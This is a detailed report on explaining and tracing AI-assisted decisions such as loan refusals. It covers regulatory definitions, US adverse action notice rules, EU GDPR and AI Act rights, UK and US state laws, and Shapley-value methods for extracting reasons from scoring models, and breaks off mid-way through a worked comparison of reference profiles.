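# Explainability and traceable human judgement in AI decisions: what boards, regulators and customers expect and what firms deliver

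## What is asked of an AI decision, and who asks

Lenders, employers and insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a payout. The AI is often a machine-learned model, a formula that software has fitted to past cases and that turns facts about a person into a score or recommendation. When the decision goes against that person, someone usually has to account for it. Their ability to do so depends partly on explainability and traceability. Explainability is the extent to which someone can explain a system's output to a human. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards which data, model version, rules and people produced a particular decision.

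People who ask for an account of an AI decision may want a reason for the result, an understanding of the model, a record of how the result was produced, or a named person who is accountable for it. These requests are easily confused because "why?" can mean any of them, but a firm can meet one and fail to meet the other three.

### A refused loan

A hypothetical lender scores every loan applicant with a machine-learning model and approves those who score 580 or above. One applicant scores 520. A member of staff reviews the file and confirms the refusal, and the applicant writes to ask why.

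The 520 is only an output until the reviewer confirms the refusal, which makes it an outcome for the applicant. That confirmation is the point of decision, the last moment when a person could still change the result.

Suppose the lender replies that the applicant's existing debts are too high. The applicant may find this reason perfectly clear. But the lender may have got it from software that probes the model from outside, and possibly nobody on the staff understands the model itself. Nobody may have kept the version of the model that ran that day, and the letter may carry no name. The reason may also be wrong. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) sets two separate requirements, that the recipient understands the explanation and that the explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its output. Researchers often call the second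 property faithfulness. It is also separate from whether the decision was right, since the lender could refuse a loan that would have gone bad and still give a false account of why.

The lender could instead use a model that anyone can understand, a one-page table of points for income, debts and years of credit history. But if the lender threw away the figures entered for this applicant, nobody could work out how the score came to 520 or discover a mistyped income. The letter might still mention only lending criteria.

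A lender with good engineers might have the opposite problem. For each decision, it keeps a full decision record, which contains the inputs, the model version, the output, the threshold of 580, what the reviewer did and any reasons the reviewer stated. An engineer can feed the same inputs to the same version and get 520 again, which shows that the record is good. But if the model is too complex to read and the reviewer left the reasons blank, the applicant can't learn from the record why the decision was made. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) uses a definition of traceability that also includes how a system was created and for what purpose, so even this record would fall short. For the loan, meeting that definition would mean knowing why the lender set the threshold at 580 and what the model's builders meant it to predict.

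Say the named person is the head of lending, who signs the refusal letter and gives a direct number. *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, by Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, defines accountability as answerability, meaning that an agent has to justify its conduct to a forum, which asks questions and passes judgement. An account of this relation has to specify who answers, to whom, about what, by what standard and with what consequence. Here the head of lending would answer for the refusal to the applicant, and perhaps later to a court. The standard would be the lender's policy and the law, and the head of lending might have to reverse the refusal or see the lender pay a fine. The signature establishes only who answers, and a manager with no reasons and no record can apologise, reverse the refusal or take the blame, but cannot justify it. Novelli and colleagues describe arrangements that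 keep the punishment but neglect the justification as surrogates for accountability.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives a scenario in which a bank's chatbot advises customers on mortgages, while human loan officers keep the formal authority to lend. A customer follows the chatbot's guidance and then learns from the underwriters that the product is unsuitable. The bank knows who decides on loans, but its investigators don't know which model version was in use at the time, what instructions engineers had given it, or what approvals preceded its release. According to the paper, in many current deployments this information is scattered across configuration files, developers' logs and email threads.

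A firm can meet some of the four demands without meeting the others. A name is probably the easiest to supply and the least useful on its own. Ojewale and colleagues hold that accountability needs identifiable actors, ways to question them and the possibility of consequences, and that all of these depend on records.

A further problem is whose name it should be. Kroll argues in *Accountability in Computer Systems* that a system's creators, operators and controllers must all answer for its outcomes, and in the loan case those could be three different organisations or departments. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *What goes into an explanation?* that the applicant needs a direct way to reach the role or team that reviews decisions, but that the firm need not identify an individual. The same text separates "rationale" (why), "data" (what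 went in) and "responsibility" (who) explanations, much like the division above. It is part of the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which the ICO placed under review after a new data law passed in June 2025.

### Two words that trade places

The similar terms explainability and interpretability add to the confusion. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) is a paper for the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), an arm of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors. It defines explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, such as why the model recommended refusing an application. It defines interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, and so how it reached that recommendation.

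The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the words the other way round. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a risk framework that NIST is now revising, defines explainability in terms of a system's mechanisms (the "how") and interpretability in terms of what an output means given the system's purpose (the "why"). Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the clash in a footnote.

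*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) bases NIST's distinction between explanation and interpretation on experiments on how people make sense of numbers. For a rejected rental applicant, an explanation sets out the equation with its coefficients, puts in the applicant's values and shows that the resulting probability falls below the threshold. An interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history and should build one up. Similarly, when a car's warning light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should see a mechanic.

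The swap is not exact. Broniatowski notes that an analyst able to read the equation might also see that rental history contributed most to the rejection, so the same fact can appear on both sides, as a coefficient and as advice. NIST's own publications also differ. In another one five months later, Phillips and colleagues counted any evidence, support or reasoning about a system's output or process as an explanation, which covers both.

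A lender that orders an "explainable" model, meaning one that provides reasons it can give its customers, might receive a technical description of the mechanism from a supplier who follows NIST. Each could cite a respectable document in support of its reading, and the misunderstanding could cost someone money. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC concede that the field has "a certain terminological inconsistency". In *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), they use "explainability" as an umbrella term for the property that lets a given audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour.

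From here on, this report uses both words in the FSI's sense. A model that people can read, such as a decision tree with its branching if-then rules, is also one they can explain. A model too complex to read, a "black box", can still be explainable, because a firm can compute a post hoc explanation by analysing the model's behaviour after the event. One common method uses Shapley values, which divide the difference between one score and a reference score among the inputs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that explainability comes in degrees, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may well find that the answer is "yes, to a certain extent".

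A reason can also be true of the applicant without having affected the score. The March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC document distinguishes a rationale from a justification. A rationale for a single decision identifies causes that affected it. A justification is information that would be enough to choose that decision, whatever the system actually relied on. Suppose the applicant's debts would be enough for a refusal under the lender's written policy, but the model marked the applicant down mainly for a short credit history. "Your debts are too high" is then a justification but not the rationale. The draft counts a statement of either as an explanation, so an applicant who is told only about the debts could pay them off, reapply and still be marked down for the short credit history.

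Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model behaves overall, and a local one describes how it produced a single output. For simple models, a global explanation can also provide local ones. Phillips and colleagues point out that the coefficients of a regression explain the model for all inputs, and putting in one person's values explains that person's result. With the loan, a global explanation might be that missed payments lower scores more than anything else, but our applicant may never have missed one. Only a local explanation can answer the letter, though even a good explanation of this refusal would not show whether the model treats people under 25 unfairly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues therefore expect developers, validators and regulators to care more about global explanations, and individual customers about local ones.

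### Who asks, and what they do with the answer

The applicant can use an explanation to contest the refusal or to do better next time, and the ICO lists both among the purposes of a rationale explanation. To contest the refusal, the applicant needs to know whom to send the objection to and what data went into the decision, since a wrong income figure is about the strongest objection there is. To do better next time, the applicant is better served by a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome, for instance that the lender would have approved the loan had the debts been 15% lower. US law already requires a lender to send specific reasons with a refusal, in a document called an adverse action notice.

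A reviewer confirmed the refusal, and where a person is meaningfully involved in a decision, the ICO expects the firm to explain how and why that person reached their judgement in light of the AI output. Meaningful involvement means review by someone with the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. The reviewer therefore also needs an explanation, before the point of decision. A reviewer who sees only "520, refuse" has little to help them resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it.

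A financial supervisor, the public authority that oversees a bank or an insurer, mostly wants to test the firm. It treats an individual decision, such as a refused loan, as at most a sample. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the models they use in critical activities, so that the supervisor can judge whether the outputs are appropriate and hold the firm to account. A model that nobody can explain might discriminate unlawfully or underprice risk for years without anyone noticing. Supervisors therefore look at model risk management, a firm's procedures for documenting, validating, monitoring and challenging its models.

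Boards oversee the risk that the firm takes on by relying on models at all. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' summary, the international standards for the models that banks and insurers use to calculate their capital make the board and senior management ultimately responsible for understanding the consequences and limitations of model outputs. A director has little use for the reasons behind one score of 520, and would do better to ask how many refusals rest on a model that no one at the firm can explain, how often reviewers overturn its decisions, and who would notice if it went wrong.

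One document is unlikely to serve all of these people. Phillips and colleagues observe that a detailed explanation may be accurate but of little use to a lay reader, while a short one may be clear but omit much of what the system does. Yet according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, most existing rules on models in finance do not distinguish between audiences.

The business customer both asks for explanations and owes them. If our lender rents its scoring model from a supplier, it must get from the supplier the information it will later have to give the applicant, the supervisor and its own board. The EU's AI Act calls the supplier the provider and the lender the deployer, and gives each of them duties when the system is high-risk, meaning that it has one of the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring or recruitment.

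Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, argue that EU law is becoming clearer about who bears the duty, but that the organisation that must explain a decision often does not hold the evidence. A decision typically results from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and human interventions, with different companies controlling different links. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal with little supervision, can add further links. Jankov and Piernot write that firms using an outside AI service often log its inputs and outputs but not the model version, configuration or thresholds. Suppliers also update and replace the models they host. If the supplier did so between the refusal and the applicant's letter, our lender can look up the 520 but may be unable to find out what produced it.

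## What the person affected must be told

Our lender has to answer the applicant's letter whether or not it can still work out what produced the 520. What the answer must contain depends mostly on where the applicant lives. In the United States, a refusal triggers the duty to give reasons, whether a model, a loan officer or both made the decision. In the European Union, the older right to an explanation depends on automation, so a lender that puts a person between the score and the refusal may fall outside it. A newer EU right covers such mixed decisions, but it is unclear whether anyone can use it yet. The UK and California also tie their rules to automation, while Colorado will soon require banks to show customers the data.

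### Reasons for every refusal: the American rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending, and in 1976 Congress amended it to require lenders to give reasons when they take "adverse action". This includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit. The details are in Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers.

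The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender that refuses a completed application to notify the applicant in writing within 30 days of receiving it. The notice must state the action taken, the lender's name and address, the ban on discrimination, and the federal agency that oversees the lender. It must also either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. If the applicant asks for the reasons within 60 days of the notice, the lender must provide them within 30 days of receiving the request.

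Under Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must be the principal ones. It isn't enough to cite internal standards or policies, or to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, even with exact figures such as "You scored 520 and we require 580."

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. If a lender refuses an applicant because of the age of their car, the notice must say so, even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, though it treats more than four as unlikely to help.

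Regulation B requires what the ISO/IEC draft calls a rationale, not a justification. Telling our applicant "your debts are too high" would therefore break the rule if the model had marked them down for a short credit history.

When a lender combines a score with human judgement, the commentary requires reasons from whichever part the applicant failed. If the score of 520 decided the refusal and the reviewer only confirmed it, the reasons must come from the model. If the lender instead treats scores between 500 and 580 as a grey band and leaves those files to the reviewer's judgement, a refusal needs reasons from both the model and the reviewer, including whatever the reviewer looked at in the file. In that case, the lender cannot write a lawful notice if the reviewer recorded no reasons.

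There are few exceptions to a lender's duty to notify applicants and give reasons, and neither a model's complexity nor a supplier's trade secrets is one of them. A lender need not notify someone who expressly withdraws an application, and it may respond to an incomplete application by asking for what is missing. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give its reasons orally. Businesses with revenues above $1 million get written reasons only if they ask for them in writing. When a broker sends one application to several lenders and the applicant accepts an offer from one, the others need not send a notice.

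A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, often adds to what the same letter must say. It applies when a decision relies on a consumer report, such as a credit file bought from a reporting agency, and it covers employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders. According to the US Federal Reserve, the notice must give the agency's name, address and telephone number, state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it, and tell consumers that they have a right to a free copy of the report. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose that score and generally up to four key factors that lowered it. Those factors explain the agency's score, but the lender may have refused for some other reason, so under the commentary, they do not replace the reasons that ECOA requires.

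The source of a record can therefore change what the applicant learns. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a lender that looks at an applicant's rental history. If the lender bought the history from a reporting company, it must name the company, but if the applicant uploaded rent receipts, there is no company to name. In either case, if rental history was a principal reason for the denial, ECOA requires the lender to say so.

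### Two circulars the bureau withdrew

Regulation B's rules on notices do not mention machine learning, but the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that they apply in the same way whatever technology a lender uses. Under the circular, a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own methods is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB added that lenders who rely on post hoc explanations, which only approximate the model, must be able to validate the approximation. It warned that this may not be possible with less interpretable models.

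A year later, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed how accurate and specific the reasons must be. Regulation B includes sample forms with tick boxes for common reasons, and the bureau told lenders not to tick the nearest box if the real reason was not listed. It also gave examples of vague reasons. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough, even if the lender believes that the profession matters only because of future income. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or the goods.

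The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were part of a batch of 67 documents. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the notice in which the bureau describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but tells its staff not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

Most of the substance survives, because the circulars mainly applied the regulation and its commentary. An appendix to Regulation B contains both the ban on ticking the nearest box and the rule that a lender who considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references" rather than the broader "insufficient credit references". The circulars created no obligations of their own, as the 2023 one stated. Diane Thompson of the National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for borrowers, argues that companies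 that ignore the law still risk private lawsuits and that courts may still find the old reasoning persuasive. That seems right. But the bureau no longer gives official support to two points that go further than the regulation's wording, namely the need to validate post hoc explanations and the examples of how specific a reason must be. A lender could now argue that "insufficient projected income" is specific enough for the applicant whose profession counted against them. That argument would be weak, since the commentary requires the factors actually scored, and the model scored the profession.

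The bureau also amended Regulation B itself in 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the changes that took effect on 21 July removed the "effects test", narrowed the rule against discouraging applicants and put new conditions on special-purpose credit programmes. None of these changes alters the notice, but removing the effects test makes it harder to use a notice to support a discrimination complaint under Regulation B. Under that test, a neutral factor could count as discrimination if it hit one group much harder than others. An applicant who learned from a notice that the lender had scored such a factor could once have based a complaint on that alone.

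Liput (2026) writes in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" on 5 May 2026. Liput runs a company that sells risk management to mortgage lenders, and the column's description of the circular closely resembles the withdrawn 2022 circular. A lender should find the bureau's own text before relying on the 2026 circular.

### A poor notice and a compliant one

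Suppose that our lender is American, that the model alone decided and the reviewer only confirmed, and that a short credit history and a run of recent credit applications cost the applicant the most points. Here is a poor notice:

> Thank you for applying for a personal loan. After careful review, we are unable to approve your application because it did not meet our lending criteria. Your score was 520 and our minimum is 580.

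Regulation B rejects both of the reasons the notice gives, though the notice is polite and the applicant may find it clear. It also leaves out the lender's address, the paragraph on discrimination, the federal agency and any way of getting the real reasons. Adding "your debts are too high" would make the notice more specific, but that reason would be false.

A compliant notice could look like this:

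> We have refused your application for a personal loan. Our main reasons were:
>
> 1. Length of credit history. Your oldest account is 14 months old.
> 2. Number of recent applications for credit. Your file shows five in the past six months.
>
> We took this information from a report by [agency, address, toll-free number]. The agency did not make this decision and cannot tell you why we made it. You can ask it for a free copy of your report within 60 days, and you can dispute anything in the report that is wrong.
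>
> [The standard paragraph on discrimination, with the name and address of the federal agency.]
>
> [The lender's name and address.]

If the model took in a credit score from the agency, the notice would have to give that score and its key factors too.

The second sentence of each reason is optional, so the lender could comply by writing only "length of credit history". The applicant would then have no way of noticing that the file showed five applications when there had been one. The notice also contains no advice, and Regulation B does not require the lender to say how long a credit history would have been enough.

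### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right of access to their data. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision about them that a machine made alone and that has legal or similarly significant effects. Unlike the American notice, this explanation has to be requested.

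The meaning of "meaningful information" was unclear for years, until a dispute over a phone contract settled much of it. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that an operator refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR because, according to the press release of the Court of Justice of the European Union, it had neither given her meaningful information about the logic behind the check nor adequately explained why it couldn't. The court that had to enforce this finding was unsure what to require of the agency, so it asked the Court of Justice.

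On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), C-203/22, that a credit agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the passage, which also requires the explanation to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. The IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, summarises the test as whether the person can understand which of their data were used in the decision.

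The Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is a concise and intelligible explanation. The explanation is supposed to help people use their GDPR right to contest automated decisions. A customer who receives several hundred coefficients has a complete and accurate description of the model but can't tell what to object to. The judgment's term "intelligible" covers Phillips and colleagues' requirement that an explanation be understandable, and "actually applied" covers their requirement that it be correct.

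The Court also suggested something that might suffice, which is to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation. For our applicant, a European lender could add a paragraph like this to the American notice:

> We calculated your score automatically from your income, your debts, your payment record, the age of your accounts and your recent applications for credit. The age of your accounts lowered it most. If your oldest account had been three years old and everything else had stayed the same, you would have scored 590 and we would have approved the loan.

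That is more than Regulation B requires and more than many lenders would volunteer, since applicants can compare such letters and learn something about the model.

Firms can invoke trade secrets, but the Court did not let them judge their own claims. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a firm claiming a trade secret must give the information to the competent court or supervisory authority, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as an in camera procedure, meaning that the court examines the secret in private. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. The practical weakness of this procedure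 is that someone asking about a €10 phone contract may have to go through a regulator or a court to find out whether the firm's claim was justified.

The lender can still argue that a person made the decision. If a person really did, Article 15(1)(h) gives no right to the logic. The Court limited this argument in an earlier case, decided in December 2023, about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that an agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Our lender produces its own score, so the right to the logic depends on whether the reviewer could have approved the loan and seriously considered doing so.

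### Article 86, which may or may not have started

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a decision is not fully automated (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, other than those for critical infrastructure. Annex III includes credit scoring, recruitment, and pricing in life and health insurance. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That last condition is easier to meet than it looks, because it depends on the person's own view.

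Someone who qualifies can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and for the main elements of the decision. Our applicant could ask what part the 520 played and what the reviewer added. If the reviewer made the real decision, the lender could refuse a GDPR request on that ground, but it would have to describe what the reviewer did in response to this one.

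Article 86 does not apply where EU law already provides the same right, or where EU or national law makes an exception. The AlgoSoc research programme argues that it therefore adds little, because the Court of Justice now reads the GDPR's rule on automated decisions broadly. The overlap is even larger for consumer loans. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets borrowers ask for an explanation whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their data. Article 86 probably matters more to a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who read the application alongside a machine's ranking.

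The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted the start date to depend on when the standards arrived, but Parliament and Council insisted on fixed dates. The Act's timetable is now as follows.

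| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original list of banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, the supervisory bodies and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything without a date of its own, including most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material; machine-readable marking of AI content by generators that were on the market before August |
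| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

On the face of the text, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date. The amended Article 113 postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and no other exception mentions it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* takes the general view that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their dates.

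A lender that wanted to refuse a request today could still argue that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk yet, because Article 6, which classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk, was postponed to December 2027. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to.

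The stronger argument rests on the amended Article 111(2), which covers high-risk systems already on the market or in service before "the date of application of Chapter III". The Act applies to operators of these systems, including deployers, only if the systems undergo significant design changes from that date. If the date is 2 December 2027, the clause covers every credit-scoring system now in use. Read literally, it suspends Article 86 for all of them, and a system without such changes could stay exempt for as long as the lender keeps it.

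The clause is ambiguous. Different sections of Chapter III start to apply on different dates, and Article 111(2) does not specify which date applies. The recital that explains it mainly concerns sparing providers new requirements and certificates, rather than taking rights away from the people their systems affect. A cautious lender would answer requests now, since it probably owes much of the same information under the consumer credit directive. An applicant should cite the directive and the GDPR first, and Article 86 as a backup.

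Even if people have a right to an explanation, they may not know to use it. The Act also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, but that duty, in Article 26, is among those postponed until December 2027. Until then, a rejected job applicant might have a right to an explanation of an AI system without anyone having to tell them it was used.

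### The UK, California and Colorado

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened the part on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four articles, which came into force on 5 February 2026. Previously, a firm needed one of three specific grounds to make a significant decision by machine alone. Now it can generally do so if it provides safeguards, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The firm must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, so a meaningful review by our lender's staff would take the refusal outside these rules.

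The right to ask for meaningful information about the logic remains in UK law. British courts don't have to follow *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which was decided after Brexit, but they may take it into account. Under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a lender that refuses someone because of information from a credit reference agency must say so and name the agency. The applicant then knows where to look for mistakes, but not the specific reason for the refusal. The UK has no general equivalent of the American notice.

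California's privacy agency finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions include those about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses must tell people beforehand what the technology is for and how it works. Afterwards, people can ask about its logic and how the business used the output in their own case. The business can leave trade secrets out of its answer. The rules do not cover decisions made by a human who understands the output and can overrule it.

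Borrowers will benefit less from these rules than the list suggests, because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes much of what a lender holds about its applicants. The rules are likely to matter more to employees and job seekers.

Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 the law will require banks to disclose clearly that they use AI in decisions that affect customers. If they refuse a loan or a new account, they must show the customer all the data the AI used and provide a way to correct it. Colorado's Department of Law has since adopted rules for the law, and according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), their definition of financial services expressly includes loan servicing and debt collection. The law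 can therefore also affect borrowers who fall behind on repayments.

Giving applicants all the data does not tell them the reasons for a decision. If a model had 300 inputs, our applicant would receive 300 entries, most of which hardly affected the score. The federal notice already supplies the main reasons. The two documents are much more useful together, because a Colorado applicant who receives both could look up the figures behind each reason and find any that are wrong.

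### Whether reasons help the people who get them

According to the legislative history that the CFPB cited in 2022, American lawmakers expected the notices to make lenders less inclined to discriminate, because they would have to explain themselves, and to help applicants improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake. The notices could discourage discrimination even if nobody read them, but the other two benefits depend on what applicants do with them.

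People can't act on a reason they don't understand, and the American rule doesn't make understanding easy. A lender need not explain how a factor relates to its decision. The CFPB reasoned in 2023 that this may make a specific reason even more important when the link isn't obvious. Someone refused because of their profession can at least object or try another lender if the notice names the profession. A notice that gives the reason as "insufficient projected income" might lead them to ask for a pay rise that wouldn't improve their score.

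PYMNTS found that 63% of US adults would let an AI agent compare credit offers for them, but this doesn't show whether they would want a full explanation of every refusal or would read the letter containing it.

How useful a reason is also depends on whether the applicant can act on it. Our applicant can't do much about a credit history of 14 months except wait, and even the European paragraph, with its three-year-old account, amounts to advice to come back in almost two years. But if four of the five recent applications belong to someone with a similar name, the applicant can dispute them with the agency this week and apply again, though only if the notice gives the number of applications.

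## How reasons are extracted from a scoring model

A lender that must give specific reasons has to work backwards from the score, because a score of 520 doesn't show what lowered it. With a simple model, this takes a few subtractions. With a complex one, the lender needs extra software and has to make choices that can change the main reason in the letter to the applicant. The methods below suit models that turn a fixed list of facts into a number. A language model that writes out its own reasons raises other problems.

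### Models that people can read

The traditional tool is the scorecard, a table that assigns points for each characteristic of an applicant. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes how lenders build one. Lenders divide each characteristic into categories, such as bands for the share of a credit limit in use. Each category gets a "weight of evidence", which measures how common it is among past borrowers who defaulted compared with those who repaid. A regression supplies a coefficient for each characteristic, and each category's points are its weight times that coefficient.

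To find the reasons, the lender compares the applicant's points on each characteristic with those of other applicants. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable comparisons. The lender can identify the characteristics on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The lender can also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

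A generalized additive model replaces the table with a curve for each characteristic and adds up the heights of the curves. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) shows that reasons are still easy to compute. For example, the contribution of debts is the height of the debt curve at the applicant's value minus its height at the reference value, regardless of the applicant's other characteristics.

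With a decision tree, the reasons are the answers along the applicant's path. If a tree leads to refusal for applicants whose debts exceed 40% of their income and whose oldest account is less than two years old, a refused applicant can read both conditions. The tree doesn't rank them, and because both had to hold, either could be the "principal" reason.

Scorecards are simple, but they score each characteristic without regard to the others. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that using 85% of a credit limit gets the same weight of evidence in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with recent missed payments. Lenders can avoid this with gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees and let the effect of one characteristic depend on the others. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction, and it makes the reasons much harder to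 extract.

### Dividing the shortfall

Nair and colleagues, who worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, set out a procedure for producing the reasons in a refusal notice. It picks a reference applicant whom the lender would approve and divides the difference between that applicant's score and the refused applicant's among the inputs. The bank later filed a patent application for the procedure, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026).

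A simplified version of our lender's model has only two inputs, debts and length of credit history. The reference is the average applicant, who scores 600. Our applicant scores 520, so the lender has to explain a difference of 80 points. It runs two invented applicants through the model. One has our applicant's debts and an average history, and scores 560. The other has average debts and our applicant's history, and scores 590.

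On their own, the debts lower the score by 40 points and the short history lowers it by 10. The remaining 30 points are lost only when heavy debts and a short history occur together, so there is no obvious reason to attribute them to one input rather than the other.

The Shapley value splits the joint points by averaging each input's effect over the possible orders in which the inputs change. The calculation starts from the average applicant and switches one input at a time to our applicant's value. If debts change first, the score falls from 600 to 560, a loss of 40. If debts change second, it falls from 590 to 520, a loss of 70. Debts therefore account for the average, −55 points. History lowers the score by 10 points if it changes first and 40 if it changes second, so it accounts for −25. The two shares add up to the full 80-point drop, and each includes half of the 30 joint points.

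The rule comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a coalition among its players. In words, an input's share is the average change in the score when that input switches from the reference value to the applicant's value, taken over every order in which the inputs could switch. In symbols, for input *k* out of *n*:

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

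The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out *k*, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. The term v(S) is the score of a hypothetical applicant who has our applicant's values for the inputs in S and the reference values for the rest. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S switch before *k*. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half, so the formula gives the averages above.

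The formula needs a score for every possible combination of inputs, which means four scores for two inputs, 64 for six and more than a million for twenty. SHAP, the common software method, therefore relies on approximations for large models and usually averages over many reference records. Nair and colleagues use a variant called Baseline Shapley, which needs only one reference profile.

A lender can also cut the work by changing related inputs together. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a borrower's card balance, credit limit and percentage of the limit used as one block. The percentage is the balance divided by the limit, so changing only one of the three would describe an impossible borrower. But the calculation then returns "revolving credit" as the reason, and the lender still has to work out whether the notice should mention the balance, the limit or the percentage.

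### The same score with a different main reason

Suppose the lender replaces the average applicant as its reference with the typical profile of applicants it barely approved, who score 580. They carry more debt than the average applicant but have longer credit histories.

| Inputs to the model | Reference: average applicant | Reference: barely approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Both reference values | 600 | 580 |
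| Our applicant's debts, reference history | 560 | 570 |
| Reference debts, our applicant's history | 590 | 545 |
| Both of our applicant's values | 520 | 520 |
| **Points due to debts** | **−55** | **−17.5** |
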